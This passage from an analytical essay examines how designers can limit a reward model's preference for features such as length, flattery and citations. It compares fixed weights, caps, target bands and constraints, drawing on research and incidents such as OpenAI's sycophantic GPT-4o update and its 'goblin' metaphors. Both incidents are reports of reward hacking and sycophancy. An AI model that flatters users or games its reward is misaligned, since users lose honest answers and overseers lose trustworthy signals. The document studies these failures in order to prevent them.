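A designer may object to the size of a feature's influence on people as much as to its influence on the reward model. With flattery, for example, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often. By the human standard, the reward models gave flattery too little weight. When retraining lowered their preference for it further, the researchers counted this as overcorrection, but designers who worry about flattery would probably be pleased. The human standard does justify reducing the preference of the three chat models used as judges in the study, which chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, but it doesn't justify reducing a model's preference for flattery below people's.

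Arena's voters also preferred answers with a very positive tone (extremely enthusiastic or very cheerful) over neutral ones 63.7% of the time. LMArena cautions that tone may correlate with quality, so the preference for tone itself could be smaller.

In the votes collected for Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. More strangely, users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users associate a long wait with careful thought, though something else about slow models could explain the pattern. If the preference is real, a reward model that matched people exactly would reward delay, which no designer would want.

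Mistakes about facts are more serious. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. If people overlook errors, their votes will give errors too little weight, and every exchange rate between another feature and errors will overvalue the other feature. People may also not recognise how they weigh features. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature most strongly linked to people's ratings, but the survey of their priorities had not asked about it.

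### Choosing better judges

Defenders of the human standard can accept all this and reply that designers should copy the right people under the right conditions, with experts as the natural candidates. The researchers who voted in *SciArena*, each of whom had published at least two peer-reviewed papers, came much closer than public voters to what a designer would want. They gave length a little over half the weight that Chatbot Arena's voters gave it. They also rewarded citations that supported a claim (0.155) and penalised irrelevant or contradictory ones (−0.154), whereas the public voters studied by Miroyan and colleagues rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

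Expertise may not be the whole explanation. *SciArena* removed formatting from the answers and gave both chatbots the same retrieved papers, which left fewer superficial differences to influence the vote. Hou and colleagues also analysed a second dataset, judged by 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise, in which a lead of one standard deviation in length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 percentage points. The effect for the researchers in *SciArena* was −1.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second dataset is small and compares only two chatbots, but using experts as judges clearly doesn't settle how much length should count.

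Another option is to give judges more information. Hou and colleagues note that even experts can be lazy about checking citations, and recommend clear rubrics and tools that show the relevant passage of a source. This should help with irrelevant citations, because a judge who sees the passage can tell that it doesn't support the claim. Asking people to rate accuracy separately may not be enough. In *Style Over Substance*, scoring each aspect of an answer separately significantly improved language models' evaluations, particularly on factual accuracy, but not those of crowd workers.

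Rubrics also affect whose weighting of features the votes reflect. A rubric writer who tells judges to penalise unsupported citations is only asking them to notice something they might have missed. But if the writer tells them that a citation should never compensate for a factual error, that determines how they should weigh two features, and a reward model trained on their votes will partly reproduce the writer's opinion.

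The most ambitious reply is that designers should copy the choices people would make after reflection. A person who enjoyed a flattering answer might choose differently after learning that it was wrong. When *SciArena*'s annotators judged the same pairs again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time, so their preferences were stable. But they had learned nothing new about the answers in the meantime. A more direct test would have people vote, show them a fact-check of both answers and ask them to vote again. If the weight on length or flattery fell in the second round, designers would have a reason to prefer the later votes. They would still have to decide how much information is enough and what to do about people who continue to prefer flattery.

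In July 2026 Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes, introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checks. Search agents check the claims in each answer, and the answer whose claims are more likely to be true wins the factual comparison. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a chatbot's factual accuracy and its popularity with voters. It doesn't object to rewarding style in itself, since good formatting and prose help people understand an answer, but it worries that an attractive answer can hide errors.

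The fact-checks count for 25% of the combined ranking by default. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that this is enough to keep inaccurate chatbots from scoring high while respecting people's preferences. Arena could not have derived that percentage from the votes, because it introduced the fact-checks to make up for what voters miss.

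## The view that designers should set the limits themselves

Arena's 25% was a design decision. Developers could likewise decide how much influence on reward is acceptable for every feature, write it down and take responsibility for it. This would let them give flattery less weight than people do.

Designers should write down the limit before they examine the reward model. If they first learn that sources add 0.5 to the reward, they might settle on a limit of 0.3 as a compromise, but if the figure were 0.2, they might settle on 0.1. Their limit would then depend on the fault it was supposed to catch. Measurement can show whether a bonus exceeds a limit of 0.15, but not whether that limit is sensible.

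### Published guidelines give directions

One might look for such numbers in the documents where AI companies describe how their models should behave. OpenAI (2025) presents its Model Spec as an outline of the intended behaviour of the models behind its products. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* reproduces the first version's list of default behaviours, which included "Express uncertainty" and "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". Both give a direction, and the second also names a counterweight, but neither specifies how much uncertainty or thoroughness is enough.

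In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew most of the detailed style guidance in its Model Spec. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports the company's reason, that style should suit each user's preferences, language and culture. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the new version with the previous one and notes that the remaining guidelines are weak defaults that context can override. Leaving the amount of detail or politeness to each conversation makes sense for a finished assistant, but a reward model still gives politeness some influence on every score, whether or not anyone has decided how much. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Without stated amounts, it is hard to tell how far a model falls short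 on hedging, for example.

Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution for its general-access Claude models as emphasising character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's rules of action. Guidance about character is unlikely to specify how many points a citation should earn, so designers who want to limit the size of a feature's influence on reward will probably have to do so in a separate document. These limits can take several forms.

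### A fixed weight

The simplest form is a formula with a stated weight for each feature. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained reward models at the chipmaker NVIDIA that rate a response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. To get a single score from the model with 70 billion parameters, they used

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity.

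One extra point of verbosity cancels half a point of correctness. *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM*, the page on which NVIDIA published the model, recommends the same weights.

The researchers arrived at −0.4 by searching for the weights that did best on RewardBench, not by judging how much a wordy answer should be penalised. For a larger reward model, the search gave −0.33. The shorter response is the right one in 60% of RewardBench's pairs, so the search may have favoured a penalty on verbosity for that reason alone.

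When the same researchers trained policies, they left out verbosity and complexity and kept the other three weights. One policy trained this way wrote answers averaging 1,497 characters, compared with 1,514 before training, so omitting the penalty did no visible harm, though the run lasted at most 64 steps. The researchers also used a method that trains the language model to produce answers with requested ratings, and there they requested 2 for verbosity and complexity and 4 for everything else. They therefore gave verbosity a weight of −0.4, a weight of zero and a target in the middle of the scale, each for a different purpose. A written limit on verbosity would have to specify which of these uses it covered.

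A fixed weight also keeps rewarding change in the same direction, however far the feature has already moved. The instructions to HelpSteer2's annotators define a verbosity of 2 as an adequate length for the request. With a weight of −0.4 on verbosity, cutting an answer from 2 to 0 adds 0.8 points to the reward, the same as cutting it from 4 to 2.

The stated weight may not capture the feature's whole influence either. In one example for annotators, the question is whether a paragraph contains any religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same content gets 3 and 2. The formula subtracts 0.8 from the longer answer for verbosity and gives it 0.65 less for helpfulness. Wordiness is probably the reason for both. In other cases the two effects could offset each other. If an extra paragraph raised verbosity by 1 and helpfulness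 by 0.5, the net change would be 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.4, or about −0.08. Designers who want to limit the influence of length therefore have to measure the change in the final score, even when they wrote the formula themselves.

### A maximum exchange rate

Designers can instead limit a feature relative to something they care about more:

effect of adding sources ≤ k × effect of correcting one factual error.

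In the invented example, k is 0.15 regardless of the scale of the scores. Designers should state whether the limit applies to each source or to all of them together, because ten sources at 0.15 each would outweigh an error.

Developers can satisfy this limit without changing the bonus. If they raised the reward for correcting an error from 1.0 to 3.4, a bonus of 0.5 would be within the limit, but the citation rate at β = 0.1 would still rise from 20% to 97%. A limit on the exchange rate keeps citations from outweighing accuracy, but it doesn't limit how often the policy cites.

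### A reward that levels off

The first few units of a feature are often valuable and later ones are not. Economists describe this with the Inada conditions, which *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) explains using bread. A little bread is worth a great deal to someone who has none. More bread is always better, but each extra piece adds less satisfaction than the last, and eventually almost none.

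Their transformation applies this idea to a reward r with a threshold τ, above which a response is good enough:

T(r) = U(r − τ + 1) if r > τ, and b × (r − τ) if r ≤ τ,

where U(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or ln C when γ = 1.

The factor b sets the penalty for scoring below the threshold, and a larger γ makes the curve flatten sooner. With b = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0, a response one point below the threshold gets −2, a response one point above gets 0.69, and a response three points above gets only 1.39.

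Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested these settings on Gemma 2B, a small language model trained with one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They transformed only the harmlessness reward and compared the resulting policy with one trained on the plain sum of the two rewards, using a larger model to judge the answers. Excluding ties, the policy trained with the transformation won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

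The levelling-off had little to do with this. Removing it while keeping the steeper penalty lowered harmlessness slightly and raised helpfulness slightly. Removing the steeper penalty while keeping the levelling-off made helpfulness drop severely, because the policy began to avoid answering. The experiment is better evidence for penalising responses that fall short than for limiting the reward for responses that are already good.

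The same curve can limit a bonus for sources. With γ = 2, U(C) is 1 − 1/C, so n sources could earn

0.15 × n / (n + 1).

The first source would add 0.075 and the second 0.025, and no number of sources would reach 0.15. A logarithm has no such ceiling. A bonus of 0.05 × ln(n + 1) grows slowly but passes 0.15 at the twentieth source. Designers who choose a curve therefore need to check both that it flattens and that it has a ceiling. They also have to pick its shape, which is harder to justify than a single number.

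### A ceiling on the whole score

Other researchers limit the total score rather than individual features. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists remedies for amplification that include bounding and reshaping the reward, stopping training early, and keeping the policy closer to its starting point.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward should have a bound, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. They propose

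new reward = σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the probability that the policy's response would beat the reference. It starts near 0.5 and can never exceed 1.

They trained Gemma2-2B with several versions of the reward and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the trained models with the starting model. The table gives some of the results after one pass through the training data, with win rates adjusted for length.

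| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model | Length relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% | 3.4 times |
| Rescaled using the minimum and maximum so far | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| Sigmoid of the difference from the reference | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

Training on the original score failed badly, and plain clipping did not help. Clipping may have failed because the mean rose with the policy's scores, which kept raising the ceiling. In a separate test with fixed ceilings, lower ceilings gave better win rates. ODIN, which discards the part of the score that tracks length, also ended with a 0.0% win rate, and its answers grew to about four times their starting length.

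However, a bound on the total hardly changes the exchange rate between features. If an answer's score equals the reference, adding sources worth 0.5 raises the new reward by 0.12 and correcting an error worth 1.0 raises it by 0.23, so adding sources is still worth about half as much as correcting an error. If the answer starts 3 points above the reference, the increases are 0.018 and 0.029, so sources are worth slightly more relative to an error than before. Near the reference, the sigmoid has a slope of one quarter, so using it is much like quadrupling β, which weakens the incentives for accuracy and citations together.

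Some of the sigmoid's benefit also comes from keeping training stable. Fu and colleagues used PPO, a training algorithm that relies on a second network to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make that network unstable. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which doesn't use such a network.

### A target band

A limit can also apply to the amount of the feature in the text, as in the style marks of *Aligning Autoresearch*. If z is the distance from the human value in standard deviations, the rule amounts to

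mark = 1 if z ≤ 1, (4 − z) / 3 if 1 < z < 4, and 0 if z ≥ 4.

Suppose people answering a question cite three sources on average, with a standard deviation of one. An answer with two, three or four sources gets full marks. An answer with five gets two thirds, one with none gets one third, and one with seven or more gets nothing. A policy therefore earns no extra reward for adding sources once an answer has two.

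The band doesn't determine how many points the mark is worth. In that system, losing one of the 12 marks completely lowers the quality score by a twelfth, so an excellent text loses more points than a poor one for the same stylistic fault. The band also requires a human value for each item, so it again reflects people's habits. If people cite too little, the designers would have to move the centre of the band themselves.

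### A tie-breaker

Designers may want a feature, such as the number of sources, to count only when two responses are otherwise equally good. Taken literally, this means choosing the better response and comparing sources only if the quality scores differ by less than some margin δ. No single score can implement this rule, because the resulting preferences can form a cycle. Suppose δ is 0.05, and answer A has a quality score of 1.00 and no sources, B has 0.96 and one source, and C has 0.92 and two sources. B beats A and C beats B on sources, but A beats C on quality.

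A workable substitute is to add a bonus smaller than any difference in quality that matters, such as 0.02 for having any sources. This keeps citations from making up for an error. But a small bonus may still have a large effect on the policy, since it determines which answers get the higher reward whenever they are otherwise equal. The original form of GRPO makes this worse by dividing each reward's difference from the average for its prompt by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. If the policy writes eight equally good answers and four have sources, those four get a value of about +1 and the other four about −1, whether the bonus is 0.02 or 5.

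The five rules below all seem to reward citations modestly. They agree fairly well on an answer with one source but differ much more on one with ten.

| Rule for the bonus | 1 source | 3 sources | 10 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.05 per source | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| The same weight with a maximum total of 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Levelling off, 0.15 × n / (n + 1) | 0.075 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
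| Target band around three sources, worth up to 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Tie-breaker | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

### A limit on the total across responses

All these rules determine the reward for a single response. Designers can also limit the total or average reward that a policy gets from a feature, and let training find the weight that keeps it within that limit. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) did this with two component rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent as that reply, such as asking a question.

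They first trained policies on each reward alone, with no KL penalty, and tracked a separate measure of quality. Quality rose with the reward and then fell. They called the turning point the proxy point, since beyond it the reward no longer works as a proxy for quality. When the two rewards were combined, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points, because the rewards were correlated.

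They then trained new policies in several ways, using the proxy points θ₁ and θ₂ as limits. The most successful was to

minimise KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to average r₁ = θ₁ and average r₂ = θ₂.

During training, each reward's weight rises while the reward's average is below the target and falls while the average is above it. The weight can become negative, and the policy then loses points for more of what previously earned it points.

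Exact targets did better than a fixed weighting, even though Moskovitz and colleagues used as many preliminary runs to tune the fixed weighting as to find the proxy points. Minimum values worked almost as well as exact targets, though the intent reward drifted above its proxy point. Maximising both rewards subject to a maximum for each, which sounds most like a cap, did worse than either, and the researchers attribute this to unstable training. When they trained for three times as long, performance held up better with exact targets than with fixed weights, which they had tuned for the shorter run.

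The values of the limits mattered too. With targets 10% lower, quality improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower point. With targets 10% higher, the policy went past the point where the rewards were useful, and final quality was again lower. Targets that allowed for the correlation between the rewards worked better than using the two separate turning points.

This is good evidence that a limit can help and that a 10% error in it can do harm. But the evidence comes from one small model and two rewards, and the measure of quality was an average of automatic scores, not human ratings. Moskovitz and colleagues also found their limits by training policies and watching what happened, so the experiment doesn't show that designers could have set good limits in advance.

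For citations, designers could set a maximum rate of 40% and let training adjust the bonus. If the policy started out citing more often than they expected, the bonus would shrink without anyone recalculating it. But the policy could average 40% by citing in nearly every answer about history and hardly any about medicine. The designers would need separate limits for different kinds of question to prevent that.

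Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, object that limits on the total keep a policy too close to its starting point. They think the problem is unfamiliar responses rather than high scores. The reward model agreed with a stronger model's preferences 76% of the time on responses in which every token could plausibly occur in its training data, but only 58% of the time on other responses. A limit on the total stops the policy from collecting more reward on both kinds of response, even though the reward model is fairly reliable on the first.

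### Whether a ceiling throws away real differences

Dai and colleagues' objection is a version of a more general one, that two responses that reach a cap earn the same reward even if one is clearly better, so training doesn't push the policy toward the better one. For this reason, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) say in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that a fixed cap isn't enough and that designers also have to decide how rewards vary below it.

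They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other then responds. The developer picks a reward between 0 and a bound B, and the policy then does what is optimal under that reward and the KL penalty. The developer wants the policy's responses to maximize the user's true utility.

In their example, a model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the first at 1 and the second at 2. If the rewards equal those values and β is 1, the trained policy is neutral only 23% of the time, and the user's average utility is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3 instead, the policy is neutral 69% of the time and the average is 1.69. Tripling the gap between the rewards serves the user better than matching the user's values, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its original behavior.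 A designer who set the reward for neutrality to what it is worth to the user would get too little of it.

Their solution is surprising, given what they say about caps. They prove that the best reward for each prompt gives B to every response whose true utility is above the average utility that the trained policy achieves, and 0 to every response below it. In the political example with B = 3, this threshold is 1.69, which lies between the values of the two answers. The reward erases every difference among the good responses. Because no reward can exceed B, giving an above-average response less than B only makes the policy write it less often, which lowers the average.

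So the paper supports the objection less than its remarks about caps suggest. A badly placed cap wastes information, but the optimal reward under a bound is even cruder than a cap. However, the proof assumes that the developer knows the user's utility exactly, and Wang, Lin and colleagues relax the threshold for practical use because the strict version can be too restrictive. Responses produced with their method for steering a model as it writes won or tied, on average, more than 66% of comparisons against each alternative, with GPT-4 as the judge.

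A threshold can also undo a limit on a single feature. Suppose B is 3 and adding sources raises the underlying score by 0.15, as the designers allow. If an answer is 0.1 below the threshold, adding sources earns 3 points. If it is far above or far below the threshold, adding them earns nothing. Designers who use a threshold or a curve should therefore apply their limits to the transformed reward, since the policy learns from it.

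Another reply to the objection is that large differences near the top of the scale are often not real. In Fu and colleagues' run on the original score, the score kept rising while the answers became much worse. Designers can also cap one feature without capping accuracy. With a maximum of 0.15 for sources, an answer with ten sources earns no more for them than an answer with three, but a more accurate answer still scores higher. Where the tenth source matters, as it might in a literature review, designers can set a higher maximum for that kind of request.

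A smooth curve such as the sigmoid never makes two different scores exactly equal, so best-of-N selection would choose the same answers as before. In training, though, it has almost the same effect on high scores as a hard cap. Two responses that are 6 and 8 points above the reference get rewards that differ by only 0.002. At β = 0.1, that difference raises the probability of the higher-scoring one relative to the other by only about 2%.

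### Two reasonable limits that allow different bonuses

Even designers who agree on what they want can set conflicting limits. In the citation example, one designer might say that sources should never be worth more than 0.15 of a factual error. Another might say that the assistant should cite sources in at most 40% of its answers, because most questions don't need them. The same person could reasonably hold both views. But at β = 0.1 and a starting citation rate of 20%, the first limit allows a bonus of 0.15, while the second allows only 0.098.

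The stricter limit depends on β, as the table shows for the same starting rate.

| β | Largest bonus under the exchange rate | Largest bonus under the 40% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.098 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.0196 |

The two limits agree only when β is about 0.153. The bonus allowed by the 40% limit also depends on the starting policy. If that policy already cites in 30% of its answers, the 40% limit allows a bonus of 0.044 at β = 0.1, while the exchange rate still allows 0.15.

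The difference arises because the limits address different worries. The limit on the exchange rate keeps a list of references from making up for a mistake, and the limit on the citation rate keeps references out of answers that don't need them. Designers who have both worries can set both limits and apply whichever is stricter. That works at β = 0.1, where any bonus from 0.02 to 0.098 is acceptable. At β = 0.02, however, the largest bonus under the 40% limit is slightly below the designers' minimum of 0.02, so no bonus would satisfy all their limits. They would have to raise β or drop one of the limits.

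## The view that only the trained model's behaviour can settle it

The 40% limit on citations applies to the policy's answers, while the exchange rate applies to the reward model. Designers who can't satisfy both could drop the exchange rate and limit only the policy's behaviour, since users read its answers and never see the reward model's scores. On this view, only training a policy with a bonus of 0.5 for sources and reading what it writes can settle whether the bonus is too large or too small.

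The earlier calculations give this view some support, since a bonus of 0.5 with β at 0.5 led to the same citation rate as a bonus of 0.02 with β at 0.02.

Behaviour is also worth checking because a policy may write responses unlike any the designers examined. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) says that in alignment tests generally, the risk measured on a fixed set of responses can differ from the risk when a model writes freely. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that a reward can be accurate on a benchmark and still fail in training, because the policy may drift towards new kinds of answers that the reward scores too highly.

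### A useful signal that weakened another one

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the relative weights of these signals shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

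OpenAI still says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

For example, suppose the main signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer. If the new signal adds 0.2 points for flattery, the answer still loses 0.1 overall, but if it adds 0.4, the answer gains 0.1, even though the main signal hasn't changed. Designers could approve of both signals and still get the wrong behaviour because of the signals' relative size.

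OpenAI didn't publish how heavily it weighted the new signal, so outsiders can't tell whether half the weight would have been harmless. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and OpenAI's early view was that each change may have contributed.

The case also poses a problem for relying on behaviour alone, because OpenAI tested the trained model before launch. Its offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update and began to withdraw it three days later. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch.

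### Too many goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after that model's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. It doesn't say how often "goblin" appeared before the launch, so the word may still have been rare.

Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average number of mentions per response was about 78 times as high with it as without it.

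OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward for playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets its researchers examined, this reward tended to be higher for answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same task that didn't. That percentage could be the same whether either word added 0.01 points or 10, so it doesn't measure the size of the bonus.

OpenAI says it unknowingly gave "particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors, but it doesn't say how high. We can't infer the size of those rewards from the rise in mentions alone, because the rise also depends on β.

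The real process also involved more than one round of training on one bonus. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but the use of creature words grew by nearly the same proportion when it was off. Some answers containing these words also ended up in the fine-tuning data for later models. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI eventually retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data.

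This case supports the behavioural view better than the GPT-4o update does. OpenAI says a single goblin can be harmless or even charming, so the complaint was about how often they appeared. Designers who had written down limits before training might have included one for playfulness, but probably not one for goblins. OpenAI found the habit while investigating users' complaints that the model was overfamiliar, because a researcher who had run into a few goblins asked colleagues to include them.

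### Four policies that look the same in an audit

Lamparth and colleagues give a mathematical reason to look beyond the audit responses. They study corrections that reduce a reward model's reliance on one unwanted feature. Developers usually estimate such a correction on the audit responses, so a check on the same responses will show that it worked. But the correction's effect on a policy depends on how features correlate in the responses the policy writes.

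The researchers prove this with an example in which each response has three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length from it. In the audit responses the three features are unrelated. In the starting policy's responses, length may be correlated with confidence or quality. If the features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, removing length from the reward changes the trained policy's averages as follows:

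change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β,

change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β.

The table shows four starting policies, with β at 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
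| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the starting policy's longer answers tend to be better. Rewarding length had been improving quality by accident, so removing the reward for length makes the answers worse.

The audit responses, the reward model and the correction are identical in all four rows, so a score that uses only the audit responses cannot be used to distinguish the outcomes, even if it includes the true quality of every response. Ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs and linear reliance, the regression measure of a feature's influence, all have this limitation.

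Lamparth and colleagues use "substitution" more broadly than its ordinary meaning, to cover any change in another unwanted feature. In their version of the example, length and confidence are positively correlated, so confidence falls. The table uses a negative correlation to show the more worrying case, and the proof holds for either sign.

The theorem applies only when the audit responses come from somewhere other than the starting policy, as they do in most public benchmarks. Designers who know β and draw the responses from the starting policy can weight each one by e^(r/β) to estimate how the optimal policy would behave, without having to train it. The estimate becomes unreliable if training favours responses that the starting policy rarely writes, because the sample will contain few or none of them.

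According to a companion theorem, developers have enough evidence if they compare a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward, and measure true quality and every unwanted feature in both. This is nearly true by definition, since the researchers define the outcomes by those same measurements, but the checklist is demanding. None of the 30 published works on bias correction that they surveyed reported everything on it. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from the researchers' own re-test. Twelve showed quality rising but did not track enough other features, and the remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on a trained policy's quality.

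### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues also produced the problem in training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a Skywork reward model with a penalty for length:

reward = r − λ × (number of tokens) / 100.

They tried λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four runs at each value and β at 0.02 throughout. They then tested the policies on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions, and on TriviaQA, where a model has to produce the answer itself. For TriviaQA, each policy also stated how likely its answer was to be right.

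| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have been satisfied. But at λ = 8 the policy got many more of the TriviaQA questions wrong and was slightly more confident. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty did not cause these changes.

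The researchers explain the result by a tendency of reward models to favour confident statements over hedged ones. Hedging also takes up words, so a length penalty further rewards the policy for leaving hedges out. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so the evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence that confidence replaced length. The experiment used only one starting policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

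It is still one of the more direct pieces of evidence that size matters when the direction is right. Halving the penalty from λ = 8 to λ = 4 kept nearly half of the reduction in length and cut the loss in accuracy to about a quarter of its size, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Developers still use penalties of this form. The final training stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly released language model, combined a Skywork reward model with a linear length penalty.

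A policy penalised for length could replace it with other features besides confidence. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to online posts about a conflict in which other readers had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the post. A penalty on length might therefore encourage endorsement. In the training experiment, however, they found no significant change in how often the policy abandoned an answer when a user challenged it.

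### Published corrections under selection

The same researchers re-tested two published length corrections, the score calibration of Huang and colleagues and the direction removal of Fein and colleagues. Five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers to each prompt, with and without each correction. The table shows how often a judge preferred the corrected model's choice on general prompts, after adjusting for length. A figure below 50% means the correction made the choices worse.

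| Reward model | Score calibration | Direction removal |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Most of these differences are small, and the adjustment for length is imperfect. But score calibration had almost eliminated the overall correlation between score and length on these prompts, and that success did not predict which reward models would choose better answers.

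The calibration also had opposite effects on different prompts. Afterwards, the four most advanced models favoured shorter answers to general prompts, but all five models favoured longer answers to school mathematics problems, four of them more strongly than before. On those problems, the accuracy of the answers AllenAI-Llama-8B chose fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

### Training at several strengths

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model on policies before claiming that the correction works. Developers can train a policy briefly or use best-of-N selection, with at least two starting policies from different model families. They should measure the target feature, answer quality and other features that might change, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The quality measure should be independent of the reward, since a judge that shares the reward model's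 preferences could miss the same faults. Developers should also report the spread of reward scores before and after the correction, because a change in scale has the same effect as a change in β.

If quality falls, they advise repeating the test with weaker corrections. The corrected reward is then

r − c × g × φ,

where φ is the amount of the feature, g is the reward model's reliance on it, and c runs from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). If some partial correction gives better answers than no correction, the full one overshot. If none does, the feature was probably carrying information that the reward needed.

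This sweep suits designers who want to shrink a bonus without removing it. In the citation example, they could train policies at several strengths that keep the bonus within their acceptable range, then compare citation rates, factual errors, length and hedging. They would learn which bonuses keep the citation rate below 40% and whether any of them reduces accuracy.

A good result applies only to the features the designers measured. If they don't measure tone, for example, they could miss that a policy now pads its answers with compliments instead of references.

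### Cost and delay

Training a policy for every candidate size takes a lot of compute. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate that one run takes hundreds of GPU-hours and say that teams therefore test most changes to a reward model on short runs or not at all. Developers also get the evidence only after they have built the reward model and trained a policy on it.

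Their answer is to forecast the behaviour. They take about 16 responses per prompt from the current policy and score them with the old and new reward models. For each feature f, the forecast is

change in the average of f ≈ κ × average over prompts of Cov(f, new score − old score),

where κ reflects how far training moves the policy. This is a covariance like the one in Shapira and colleagues' formula, but with the change in score in place of e^(r/β).

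To test it, Wang and colleagues made eight versions of a reward model that gave more or less reward for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They fixed their forecasts beforehand, then trained six starting policies on each version and on an unaltered control, for a total of 54 runs. They set aside two versions in which the responses grew out of control. For the other six, the forecasts correctly gave the direction of all 20 clearly predicted changes and explained 82% of the variation in formatting and length after 200 steps.

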